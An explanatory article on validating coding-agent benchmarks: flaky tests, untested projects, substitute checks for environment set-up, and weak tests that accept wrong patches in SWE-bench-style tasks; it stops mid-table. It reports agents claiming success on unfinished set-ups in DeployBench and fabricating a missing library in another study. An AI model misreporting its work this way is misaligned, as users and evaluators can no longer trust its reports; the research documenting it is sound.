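In the paper's example, a Maven command specifies a module, `project-aggregator`, that doesn't exist in the project. Maven prints an error listing the real modules and stops. The run fails the first check, and an LLM reads the error and changes the command to test `project-core` and `project-api`.

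Suppose the corrected run finishes but lists tests only from `project-core`. It passes the first two checks and fails the third. If another run lists tests from both modules, and its only failures are two wrong answers, the environment passes all four checks.

The fourth check would reject the attrs example, since an import error normally points to a broken environment. SWE-Bench++ avoids this mistake by running the tests on three versions of the project: the original, the original with the new tests, and the version with the full pull request. If the second version won't build because the new tests need code that only the pull request supplies, the pipeline classifies the task as a feature request and can then add the missing function names to the task description. SWE-Factory recommends leaving such tasks out, much as SWE-bench did.

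The third check is the least certain. The LLM has to judge whether all the tests ran, but its instructions don't include the number of tests to expect. The paper's sample answer confirms only that most of them ran.

### When a poor environment hides tests

Before pytest runs any tests, it imports the test files and lists the tests inside them, a step called collection. If a library is missing, collection may stop with an error. But developers can also tell pytest to skip a file when an optional library is missing. The tests in that file are then left off the list, and pytest reports no error.

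Suppose a project has 400 tests. In a poor environment, pytest finds 100 of them and 95 pass, a pass rate of 95%. In a better one, it finds all 400 and 360 pass, a pass rate of 90%. A rule that requires 95% of the discovered tests to pass would accept the poor environment and reject the better one.

*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) solves this by fixing the expected number of tests for each of 200 Python repositories. If that number is D, an environment's score is min(passed, D) / D. In the example, the poor environment now scores 95/400, or 24%, and the better one still scores 90%. The minimum caps the score at 100% if an environment finds extra tests.

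To establish D, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up to three attempts per repository to make pytest find as many tests as possible. The agent could edit only the file that builds the container. Pytest had to collect the tests twice without an error and produce the same list of names both times. The researchers also checked that the agent hadn't altered any of the repository's own files. They kept the largest count that met these conditions. The median cost was $1.05 per repository.

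This count is the largest that one agent could find, and it may be too low if the agent couldn't install an optional library. It is still much better than letting each environment set its own target. SWE-bench's lists of test names provide similar protection for bug-fixing tasks, because a missing test normally counts as failed. But if the benchmark's developers made a list in a poor environment, it omits the tests that the environment hid.

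Finding the tests is also much easier than passing them. Pan and colleagues' own set-up agent, Graph2Env, collected tests without errors in 81.0% of the repositories, but its average score by the formula was 59.3%. In the environments it built, 55.6% of the failing tests stopped with an "OperationalError", mainly because a database or another service wasn't running. Collection doesn't start such services, so it can't detect that they are missing.

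### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. It might wait two seconds for a reply that occasionally takes three, or use random numbers, or depend on another test having run first. The names in the list of tests can also change between runs. Pan and colleagues warn their agent about test names that contain the time, a random identifier or the name of a temporary file.

A flaky test, which passes or fails by chance, can make the harness reject a correct change or accept a wrong one. Flaky tests can also corrupt the lists. Suppose a test has nothing to do with the issue and fails at random 5% of the time. If a benchmark's developers run the test once before the reference fix and once after, there is a 4.75% chance (0.05 × 0.95) that it fails first and then passes. It would then enter the benchmark as a fail-to-pass test, and an agent that changed nothing would pass it 95%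 of the time.

Published figures give only a rough idea of how common unstable tests are in benchmarks. Guan and colleagues reran the tests for 523 tasks from three published benchmarks, before and after applying the reference fix, and 34 tasks (6.5%) gave unexpected results. Decayed environments may have caused some of these, and a flaky test could have given the expected results by chance. SWE-Bench++ kept 39% of the 28,513 tasks that reached its quality checks, but the checks also removed tasks with unclear descriptions.

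The usual remedy for flaky tests is to run them several times. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 tasks, ran each task's tests five times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results. SWE-Bench++ runs its tests three times with the reference fix in place and requires identical results. Because all three runs include the fix, they can't detect a test that sometimes passes on the unrepaired code.

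If a test fails with probability p and the runs are independent, it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A test that fails 5% of the time therefore passes all five of five runs with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| How often the test fails | Survives 3 runs | Survives 5 runs | Survives 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 36% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 1% |
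| 50% | 13% | 3% | almost never |

Five runs catch most tests that fail half the time but miss most that fail rarely. A 95% chance of catching a test that fails 5% of the time requires 59 runs. The real odds may be worse, because runs on the same quiet machine aren't independent. A test that fails only when the machine is busy could pass all five runs and then fail during a large evaluation.

If ten independent flaky tests remain in a task and each fails 5% of the time on correct code, the harness will reject a correct change in about 40% of runs.

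Repeated runs are much better at keeping unrelated tests off the fail-to-pass list. A test that fails 5% of the time has about a one-in-three-million chance of failing five times in a row before the fix.

A harness could also rerun failed tests when it grades an agent's change, and accept the change if they pass the second time. It would then reject fewer correct changes. But the agent's own code may cause a test to fail occasionally, for example by letting two parts of a program update the same file at once. In that case, the first failure was correct, and a passing rerun would lead the harness to accept a faulty change.

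## Projects without usable tests and the checks used instead

Many projects have no tests, and many others test only part of their code. To judge whether a set-up agent has prepared such a project properly, researchers need another check, such as whether the code compiles or the program starts.

### How many projects have no tests

*A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) reports test files in 14,153 open-source projects, only 17.17% of those it covered. The share rose with project size, from 8.4% of very small projects to 31% of medium-sized ones and 67.2% of large ones. Whether most projects lack tests therefore depends on whether one counts every small experiment on GitHub or only substantial programs.

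A project with tests may still leave whole modules untested. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) examined 599 Java projects that had tests and built successfully. In 389 of them (65%), at least one module had no tests. If a set-up agent left such a module broken, the project's tests might still all pass.

According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), 68.48% of open-source deep-learning projects have no unit tests, which are tests of individual functions or classes. The paper suggests that some of these projects come from researchers who care more about results than about testing.

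Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, looked at medical papers that develop or check statistical prediction models. Of 3,967 papers, 482 shared their code, and the team could examine 380 repositories. Only 3.9% of these, about 15 repositories, contained tests. The libraries the code needs were specified in 37.6%, and their versions in 21.6%. An agent setting up most of these repositories would have no tests to run and no list of libraries to install.

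An LLM labelled the repositories in that study. Two people also labelled 35 of them by hand, and the LLM agreed with them every time on whether tests existed. A sample of 35 would probably include only one or two repositories with tests, so this agreement is limited evidence of the LLM's accuracy.

Private code may be no better tested. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) reports that 73.7% of 4,687 repositories contributed by companies had no automated tests, and 10.0% had comprehensive tests. Fermatix AI, which collected the repositories, recruited largely from firms it already worked with, so the sample may not represent industry as a whole.

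### The projects that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark like SWE-bench needs a fail-to-pass test for every task, so it can't include projects without tests. Benchmarks of scientific software have the same restriction. *AInsteinBench* (2025), which tests coding agents on programs for fields such as quantum chemistry and fluid simulation, accepts only projects that have well-structured test suites and can build and run their tests without external data. Hardly any of the medical repositories would meet these requirements.

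Leaving out untested projects adds to the selection effect of dropping those that won't install, and it leaves an agent's overall success rate uncertain. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that 31.52% of deep-learning projects have tests. If an agent succeeds on 60% of those, they contribute 19 percentage points to its success rate across all deep-learning projects. The untested projects could contribute anything from 0 to 68 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 19% to 87%.

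The bias could go in either direction. Untested projects may be harder to set up because their developers also neglected the setup instructions. But they tend to be small, and the setup agent RAT did far better on small projects than on large ones.

Filters unrelated to tests can also distort a benchmark. For *EnvBench*, Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) wanted a large and varied set of projects for evaluating set-up agents, and did not require the projects to have tests. Their filters still left about an eighth of the Python projects they started with.

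| Step | Python projects left | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| initial search | 2,590 | projects that were inactive, had a restrictive licence, or had fewer than 1,000 commits or 10 contributors, issues or stars |
| one dependency manager | 743 | projects whose top folder had no configuration files for pip or Poetry, two common Python installers, or had several |
| no Docker files | 391 | projects with files for creating containers |
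| simple script fails | 329 | projects that a fixed installation script could set up |

The second step removed repositories that hold several projects, because it is hard to define a correct set-up for them. The third avoided running containers inside containers and excluded projects whose developers had already automated the set-up. The last step removed 62 easy projects to keep the benchmark difficult.

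The final step, which removed 62 easy projects, has a large effect on the scores. The best agent in the original experiments set up 22 of the remaining 329 Python projects, or 6.7%. If the easy projects had stayed in and the agent had set up all of them, its score would have been 21.5%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on an arbitrary Python project, because the earlier steps had already removed 85% of the candidates.

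*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) later used 100 of the 329 projects for its own evaluation and kept only projects with detectable tests. This excluded the untested projects that had passed the original filters.

### Ranking the substitute checks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, offer a useful way to compare the possible checks. They inspected the commands used to build, test and run 324 Python projects and 659 Java and Kotlin projects from EnvBench, and sorted the commands into three levels:

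- **Installability:** an installation or build command succeeds, such as `pip install -r requirements.txt`.
- **Testability:** a test command or quick check succeeds, such as `pytest` or asking a program for its version number.
- **Runnability:** the main program runs, as with `python main.py`, or an integration test shows that several components work together.

The table fits nine common checks into these levels, roughly from weakest to strongest.

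| Level | Check | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installability | install command succeeds | the installer found the listed libraries | libraries that the developers forgot to list |
| | static check for missing imports | the libraries named in the code are present | libraries that are present but won't load |
| | compilation | the code and its libraries fit together well enough to build | problems that appear only when the program runs |
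| Testability | real import | the libraries load | functions that fail when called |
| | test discovery | the test files load | whether any test can run |
| | one passing test | one small part of the program works | everything else |
| | full test suite | the tested behaviour works in this environment | untested code and real outside services |
| Runnability | documented commands | the developers' own examples work | features without an example |
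| | main program runs | the main components work together on one input | other inputs, and often whether the output is right |

Consider a Python program for an online shop, with four different faults in its environment. Assume that the test suite exercises the affected code.

| Fault | Install command | Static check | Real import | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the developers forgot to list a library | pass | fail | fail | fail |
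| a library is present, but a system file it needs is missing | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| the newest version of a library has dropped a function | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| the database isn't running | pass | pass | pass | fail, unless the tests use a substitute |

The last entry refers to mocks, which are simple stand-ins for services such as databases. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but tests that use them can't show whether the program can reach the real service. Running the main program might reveal a failed connection if the chosen command contacts that service.

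Li and colleagues count a level as reached if at least one of its commands returns exit code 0. This makes the middle level very easy to reach, since a program that can print its version number qualifies even if every unit test crashes. But a `pytest` run that passes 399 of 400 tests wouldn't qualify by itself, because a single failure makes the exit code nonzero.

A program can run on a machine that lacks the testing framework, although Li and colleagues treat each level as requiring the one below it. Many libraries have no main program, so they can reach the top level only through an integration test.

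### Checks that never run the program

*EnvBench* shows that a successful installation proves little. One agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could run terminal commands. Its installation scripts finished without an error for 310 of the 329 Python projects, but only 22 projects passed the benchmark's check. Most scripts were bound to finish without an error, because Eliseeva and colleagues built each one from commands that had already succeeded.

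An installation script can finish without an error and still leave out dependencies. The Python library tablib, which handles tables, needs optional libraries for some file formats. A script that GPT-4o-mini wrote in a single attempt ran successfully but didn't install those libraries. The terminal agent, using the same model, read the project's configuration file and installed them all with `.[all]`.

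The benchmark's check for Python is static, meaning it examines the code without running it. A tool called pyright reads every import statement and reports any for which it can't find an installed library. A Python project passes if the installation script finishes without an error and pyright reports no missing imports. A Java or Kotlin project passes if its build tool, Maven or Gradle, builds it successfully.

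Eliseeva and colleagues chose these checks mainly because they run automatically and need few resources. Earlier evaluations that ran test suites covered only 40 or 50 projects, and the one for ExecutionAgent needed people to inspect the results. Counting missing imports also gives partial credit, which helps when a project cannot be set up completely. They acknowledged that running tests is closer to how people use an environment, and suggested adding test-based checks as agents improved.

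In those first results, the best agent set up 6.7% of the Python projects and 29.5% of the Java and Kotlin ones. The check itself caused some of the Python failures. Two of the researchers, both experienced Python developers, wrote installation scripts for 30 of the projects, and only 20 passed. Six of the ten that failed had only one or two missing imports. The causes included leftover references to a Python 2 module and imports determined only at runtime, which pyright can't resolve. A perfect agent might therefore score only about two-thirds on this benchmark. The best automated method passed on three of the same 30 projects, compared with the developers' 20.

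Compilation is a stronger check than looking for missing imports. A Java compiler normally checks that every function the code calls exists and accepts the inputs it is given, so it would catch the dropped function in the online shop, but not the database being off. The benchmark's two build commands also differ in strictness. The Maven command, `mvn compile`, compiles only the main code, while Gradle's `build` normally runs the tests as well.

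### Importing the code and discovering its tests

Importing a library runs its start-up code and loads any compiled parts, so it can expose a missing system file. Test discovery, which pytest calls collection, checks a little more because the test files usually import much of the project.

Repo2Run is the best-known set-up agent to rely on discovery. Hu, Peng and colleagues built it to prepare many projects automatically, because code that runs is useful for improving language models (*Repo2Run*, 2025). Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, describes how the agent works. It saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change it, and restores the snapshot if the command fails. After each round of changes, it can run the collection step alone with `pytest --collect-only`. Once collection succeeds, Repo2Run turns the successful commands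 into a file that builds the container, and tries the build from scratch.

In its own evaluation, Repo2Run prepared environments that could load the tests, though not necessarily run them, for 86.0% of the projects. Pipreqs, a simple tool that works out a project's libraries from its import statements, did so for 6.0%.

Test discovery can also fail in a good environment. If one test file has an error that would stop it loading on any machine, pytest reports a failure for the whole collection. An agent that must get a clean result may then waste time on a bug in the project, or change files it should leave alone.

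Zhou and colleagues give an example of the difference between finding tests and running them. The Python library for the database TerminusDB has integration tests that need a running database server. Two agents, Qwen Code and SetupX, each started the server and installed the library. Qwen Code stopped after discovering 1,499 tests. SetupX ran a file of integration tests, of which 122 passed and 5 were skipped. Qwen Code's environment may also have been able to run the tests, but discovering them didn't show that it could.

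Newer agents still use discovery as a goal. Graph2Env, which Pan and colleagues published in September 2026, can aim for either discovery or a full test run. Its results, described earlier, showed that environments that meet the discovery goal often fail many tests.

Requiring one test to pass is a modest improvement. Installamatic, an earlier set-up agent, used this rule on 40 Python projects and succeeded with 21, according to Eliseeva and colleagues. A pass shows that some code ran, but the test may check only a short calculation that needs no libraries. If a project has a worthwhile test suite, running all of it gives much better evidence that the set-up worked.

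### Documented commands and SetupX's two-agent verdict

Even an untested project may have a README with example commands. SetupX uses these alongside the tests. Zhou and colleagues define F_R as everything a repository says users should be able to run, including its test suite and documented commands. An environment E is valid if none of these fails because of the set-up:

∀f ∈ F_R, Run(f, E) ∉ C_fail

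Here C_fail is the set of failures that the set-up caused, such as a missing compiler or incompatible libraries. It excludes bugs in the project itself. The definition also requires that the environment can be saved as a reproducible container.

SetupX's definition is far stricter than HerAgent's because it covers every command that the project documents, while HerAgent needs only one successful command at a level. It is also harder to apply, because it requires deciding what caused each failure. In SetupX, two LLM agents, a Prosecutor and a Judge, make that decision and examine the environment after the set-up agent has finished.

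The Prosecutor looks for faults in a fixed order:

1. It identifies the project's language and build tool, and reads the record of what the set-up agent did.
2. It imports the main libraries, using the same copy of Python that the set-up agent configured.
3. It tries some of the commands in the README.
4. It runs the test suite.
5. It writes a list of charges, each with evidence. Its instructions tell it to bring a charge when in doubt.

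The Judge then runs one or two commands to check each charge. It dismisses a charge if the evidence is wrong, the problem concerns an optional library, or something outside the environment caused the problem. If any charge remains, the environment fails.

This split should reduce false fails, since the Judge can reject the suspicious Prosecutor's weaker charges. It does less to prevent false passes, because the Judge is instructed not to conduct an open-ended investigation, so a fault that the Prosecutor misses is not penalized. The Prosecutor also tries only some of the documented commands, although the definition covers all of them.

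Zhou and colleagues used this procedure to check three specialised set-up tools: ExecutionAgent, Repo2Run and the agent from *EnvBench*. Success rates based on the tools' own signals, such as a container that built or an installation command that returned 0, were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than those based on the two-agent verdicts.

The gap was largest for *EnvBench*, whose static check accepted 90% of the 100 repositories. Only 38% passed when the Prosecutor tested whether the libraries could be imported. If those verdicts are right, at least 52 of the 90 environments that the static check accepted were faulty. However, 38% is also the *EnvBench* agent's pass rate under the full procedure, so some of the 52 may have failed on their tests or documented commands rather than on imports.

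SetupX passed on 92% of the repositories, compared with 73% for the general coding agent Claude Code and 59% for ExecutionAgent. Part of SetupX's lead came from a collection of fixes it had learned on other projects. Without that collection, it passed on 82%.

The verdicts should be treated with some caution. The same model, qwen3.5-plus, set up the projects and acted as both Prosecutor and Judge, so a misunderstanding about a project could affect both the environment and the verdict. SetupX also has an advantage because, while it works, it can call a separate agent that runs the tests and analyses failures in much the same way as the Prosecutor. The other tools weren't designed to meet that standard. Matter found that both SetupX and Repo2Run mostly accepted environments in which the agent had fabricated a missing library.

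All 100 repositories had tests, so the results also provide little evidence about untested projects. Zhou and colleagues included the import step partly so that the procedure would still work when tests are few or absent, but the verdicts on this benchmark can't show how well it works in those cases.

People can write the checks instead of leaving them to a model. In *EnvAgent*, Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,108 checks for 54 repositories in seven languages, or about 39 per repository. Their benchmark is also called EnvBench but is unrelated to the earlier one. The checks test, for example, whether the right version of a library is present and whether a required feature works. They can catch a container that builds and starts but lacks a necessary program.

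With four models, their agent produced an average of 43.5 environments that built and ran, compared with 23.5 for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. It scored 62.02 on a measure that also included the hand-written checks, compared with 24.19 for the others. These checks don't depend on a model's judgement, but somebody has to study every repository to write them.

### Running the research itself

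Since research code so rarely has tests, two benchmarks from 2026 ask whether the research program runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, chose 44 machine-learning repositories created since January 2024. Agents had to prepare each one without changing its existing files. The harness then applied a series of checks:

| Check | What has to work |
|---|---|
| C0 | pyright looks for missing imports |
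| C1 | training or using the model works on an ordinary processor |
| C2 | the machine-learning library can access the graphics card (GPU) |
| C3 | a real computation works on one GPU |
| C4 | training works across several GPUs |

C0 is the *EnvBench* check, used here only as supporting information. It can't detect a library built for the wrong version of the GPU software, a common fault that may appear only when a calculation starts. The harness skips checks that don't apply to a project and leaves them out of the success rate. Success rates were much lower for running the research program than for accessing the GPU. The best of four agents passed the multi-GPU check on 37.5% of the projects that supported multiple GPUs.

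*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) went further and required the agent to get an experiment from a research paper running. Its 51 tasks are based on research in machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing published between 2008 and 2025. For each task, the agent received the paper, its code and a new virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Five tasks involve building and starting a modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so a container wouldn't have been enough.

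After the agent finished, a hidden program ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. It first searched the log for general problems, such as missing libraries and crashes, then checked for the outputs that the experiment should produce. The researchers wrote the output checks by hand for each task. They also prepared every environment themselves and confirmed that it passed, which showed that every check could be satisfied.

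The five models, all run through the same agent software, passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed the most. The general log search caught 82 of the 181 failures. The other 99 (54.7%) appeared only when the harness checked for the experiment's expected results, so a check for only crashes and error messages would have accepted them.

For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's own library for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training only a small number of additional values. It then wrote a small test with a toy model, saw it pass and reported success. The hidden check ran the paper's training script on 64 examples for three steps. The script stopped with an error because the `huggingface_hub` library, which the toy test hadn't needed, was missing.

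In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped by itself before it ran out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these cases and only partial success in another 32. GPT-5.4-Mini, for instance, gave up on the storage system SILT and correctly reported that its set-up was incomplete.

In 86 of the 102 cases where an agent stopped early, it had done more than import a library. It had run a meaningful part of the project, such as a script or a training command, but this was the wrong part or too little of it. The standard instructions may have encouraged this by asking the agent to run "a simple test" before finishing. An agent following them could easily choose a test that was too simple.

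SILT, which dates from 2011, also shows that installing a program can require changing it. The code relied on old library versions that no longer worked on a modern system. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded by writing a 52-line replacement for one missing component and editing eight other source files. *DeployBench* allowed these edits because old research code often can't run without repairs, whereas *ResearchEnvBench* would have forbidden them.

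A short experiment provides limited evidence. For example, running AdaLoRA for three training steps shows that its main components load and work together, but not whether it achieves the accuracy reported in the paper. Running every experiment in full would take much more compute, and the benchmark has only 51 tasks because even the short versions had to be prepared by hand.

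## Wrong changes that pass the tests

A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a few tests to confirm that the fix works, and has little reason to think of the wrong fixes someone else might write. A benchmark that reuses these tests needs them to reject any wrong change an agent submits, which is harder. Many are weak, meaning they leave required behaviour unchecked.

### What developers' tests leave out

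Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django. The issue asked for a new way of passing a password to the PostgreSQL database program, using an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts). Python accepts only text in these variables, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. Many agents left the conversion out:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # reference fix
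env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # agents' changes
```

The developers' test used the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so code passes with or without the conversion to text. Agents submitted 25 changes without the conversion, and the benchmark counted all 25 as solved. One came from the agent that led the leaderboard at the time. These changes fail if a user's settings contain the number 123456 as the password, and a test with a numeric password rejects them.

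This is a fairly mild error. As the paper summarises it, the issue was only a request for a different way of passing the password, and someone who thinks passwords should always be text could defend the 25 changes.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer mistake in another Django task. The function `escape` rewrites special characters so that text is safe to show on a web page. A second function, `urlize`, reverses that rewriting before it turns web addresses into links. The issue called for a new format for the output of `escape`, so `urlize` needed a matching update. The agent Trae updated only `escape`, which left `urlize` expecting the old format. The change passed because the developers' test checked only `escape`.

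Li and colleagues examined why the tests in 77 tasks had accepted a deliberately wrong fix. In 43 of the tasks (56%), the tests tried too few inputs, as with the password. In 15, they covered only one path through the changed code. For example, one fix had to work with both a user's own version of a function and the default version, but the test used only the user's version. In 13 tasks, the tests checked too little of the result. One of these fixes was supposed to produce a series of `Page` objects, but its test converted everything to plain lists before comparing the contents, so it couldn't detect objects of the wrong type. In the other 6, the tests left out a relevant condition in the program's environment.

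### Tests that the harness doesn't run

SWE-bench's harness runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, so it sometimes misses a wrong change that another of the project's tests would catch. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files on 877 changes, written by three agents, that had passed on SWE-bench Verified.

They counted a change as wrong if it failed a test that the reference fix passed. They reran each such test 20 times with the reference fix to exclude flaky tests, and ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for spaces at the end of a line. That left 68 wrong changes, or 7.8%.

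In one of these tasks, Django had to save session data in an older format when a particular setting was on. An agent's change passed the selected tests, but it wrote data that Django's existing decoding function couldn't read. A test in another file caught the problem.

Running the full suite is an easy improvement because the tests already exist, although it takes longer. A failed test is fairly convincing evidence that the change is wrong, since the project's developers wrote the test and their own fix passes it. Wang and colleagues recommend running all of a project's tests by default, except those that don't check what the program does.

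### Comparing changes with the reference fix

Even a full test suite misses errors that the developers never thought to test for. One way to find them is to compare an agent's change with the reference fix. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *SWE-Bench+* by reading the code of 251 accepted changes from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Three of the researchers examined each change independently. They attributed 78 of the false passes (31% of the accepted changes) to weak tests: 32 changes were wrong, 37 were incomplete, and 9 edited a different file or function from the reference fix. For tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they attributed 25 of 112 accepted changes (22%) to weak tests.

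Reading code to judge a change is slow, doesn't produce a test that would catch the same mistake next time, and can lead to the wrong verdict. In one of the study's examples of an incorrect fix, the task was to let programs go through an ordered set backwards. The reference fix reverses the dictionary in which the set stores its items, while the agent's change reverses the dictionary's keys. The two changes appear to do the same thing, because reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, but the study concludes that the outputs differ. Editing a different file from the one the developers edited also doesn't prove that a change is wrong.

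Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a tool that writes tests to show where two changes behave differently. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff skips any change that matches the reference fix apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that contain the changed code or lead to it.
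3. For each function, it gives an LLM both changes, the relevant code and examples of how existing tests reach that code. The LLM writes ten test files, which should pass with one change and fail with the other.
4. If a file doesn't separate the two changes and some of its tests fail with both, the LLM gets two chances to repair it.
5. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each change. It keeps the test if it passes every time with one change and fails at least once with the other.

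A flaky test that fails 5% of the time with either change still has about a 46% chance of being kept. Someone also has to check what a difference in test results means.

PatchDiff found differences from the reference fix in 260 of the 877 changes (29.6%), although it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of those 260. Aiming its tests at the changed code seems to have been essential. The researchers could also try two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the changes. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of these, and the other two tools found none. The general-purpose tools often failed to produce tests, partly because of errors and difficulty setting up the projects.

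Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the 260 changes by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong changes solved the issue but broke something else. In the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the coordinates were ordinary numbers. An agent fixed this by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference fix correctly reported an error, but the agent's change accepted the point. Of the other wrong changes, 6 solved only part of the issue, 3 added harmful, unrelated edits, and 2 contained plain coding errors.

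The undecided cases mostly involved details missing from the issue. According to one issue, Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures because a figure's canvas, the object that displays it, can't be saved. An agent's change saves the figure without its canvas, and the reloaded figure has none. With the reference fix, the canvas is still accessible after reloading. The researchers had no basis for choosing between these behaviors because the issue didn't specify whether a reloaded figure should have a canvas.

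If the 77 changes are representative, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 had failed the developers' full suite without PatchDiff detecting a difference. Together these make up about 11% of the 877 accepted changes, which is the study's estimate. This estimate counts every undecided change as acceptable, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to 31%. The true rate therefore depends heavily on what developers would expect when an issue doesn't specify a detail.

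UTBoost, in which Yu and colleagues also found SWE-bench's parsing errors, uses a similar comparison but keeps the new tests for grading. It gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. GPT-4o chooses the files where new tests belong, then the functions or classes, then the lines, and tries 61 times to write the tests. UTBoost runs them with the reference fix and with agents' accepted changes. When the results differ, two of the researchers review the tests and the changes to decide whether the original tests were at fault.

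In one task, the plotting library Seaborn had to fit a curve to pairs of x and y values even if some values were missing. The original test included missing values in both x and y. Code written by an IBM agent removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. UTBoost added a test with a value missing only from x, and the agent's code failed it.

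UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 accepted changes for those tasks, and UTBoost's new tests rejected 92 of them (15.7%). The project's better-known total of 345 wrong changes covers both Verified and Lite and includes some that were accepted because of parsing errors, so weak tests don't account for all of them.

UTBoost needs an accepted change from an agent to compare with the reference fix, so it can't examine the tests for a task that no agent has solved yet. It also can't find a gap in the tests unless an agent's wrong change has already passed because of it.

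### Strengthening tests with deliberate errors

Mutation testing avoids this dependence on agents. Researchers have used it since the 1970s to measure the quality of tests. They create a mutant by adding a small error to a correct program, then run the tests on it. If the mutant passes, the tests have missed the error. Change C in the `split_bill` example, which passed the tests but could lose a cent, would make a good mutant. Once someone finds such a mutant, they know which test to add.

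SWE-ABS combines mutants with a more direct attempt to fill gaps in the tests. Using GPT-5, it goes through seven steps for each task:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, then writes additional tests.
2. It reviews these tests for details that belong only to the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. Programmers call this slicing.
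4. The pipeline measures which of these lines the tests run, and the model writes tests for those they miss.
5. The model writes up to two mutants of the reference fix, which must pass the original tests but behave incorrectly.
6. Three LLM judgements decide, by majority, whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference fix.
7. If a wrong mutant passes the tests written so far, the model adds one that rejects it. If a mutant that behaves like the reference fix fails a test, the model loosens the test.

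Steps 5 to 7 are necessary because a test can run a line without checking what it does. For example, one task from the astronomy library Astropy involves a type of data file in which "NO" marks a missing value. Users should be able to write it in any mixture of capital and small letters, but the model wrote a mutant that accepted only "NO" and "no". The mutant passed the original tests because they used only those two spellings. It would fail a test that used "No".

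Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 accepted changes from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of the changes (19.8%), including at least one in 251 of the 500 tasks. The cost averaged $2.50 per task.

With only its early steps, before the search for unused lines, the method rejected changes in 190 tasks. Adding tests for unused lines raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. So most of the gain came from showing a strong model the reference fix and asking it to write more tests, and very little came from making sure that the tests ran every relevant line.

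The researchers read 100 of the rejected changes and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one case of faulty logic, Django's administration pages were supposed to show a "Save as new" button to anyone with permission to add records. The old code required permission to change records instead. The agent's code required both permissions, and the original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

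The same method rejected changes that had passed the tests in 97 (65%) of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with larger and harder tasks in several languages. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% on Verified. Still, it suggests that harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

Li and colleagues' tool, PROBE (called STING in an earlier version of the work), starts by producing the mutants in two ways. It applies 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with `False` or changing `>` to `>=`. It also prompts GPT-5-mini for ten versions of the reference fix that are slightly wrong but that a developer might plausibly have written. PROBE then removes duplicates and mutants that seem to behave like the reference fix, and runs the original tests on the rest.

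In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one mutant passed the tests. Mutants generated by the LLM passed in 380 tasks, and those generated by the fixed rules passed in only 50. More than half of the mutants that passed altered a condition, so the tests often don't check what the program does when a condition has the opposite result.

For each surviving mutant, an LLM tries to write tests that tell it apart from the reference fix. PROBE keeps a test only if it meets three requirements:

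- the reference fix passes it;
- at least one surviving mutant fails it;
- it doesn't depend on how the developers happened to write their code.

In the `escape` task, PROBE made a mutant with a faulty `urlize` that passed the original tests. The LLM then wrote a test that runs text through both functions and checks the final link. Trae's change also failed this test, although PROBE doesn't use agents' changes to find gaps.

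PROBE produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. In the other 174 tasks with surviving mutants, no new test met all three requirements. The model may have failed to write a suitable test, or the mutants may not have been wrong. The 77% may therefore overstate how many tasks have weak tests. It also doesn't measure how often real agents make the errors in the mutants.

### Why the estimates differ

The published rates of false passes range from about 1% to about 31%, and they measure different things.

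| Method | Accepted changes examined | What counts against a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench+ | 251, from one agent | researchers judge it wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place | 78 (31%) |
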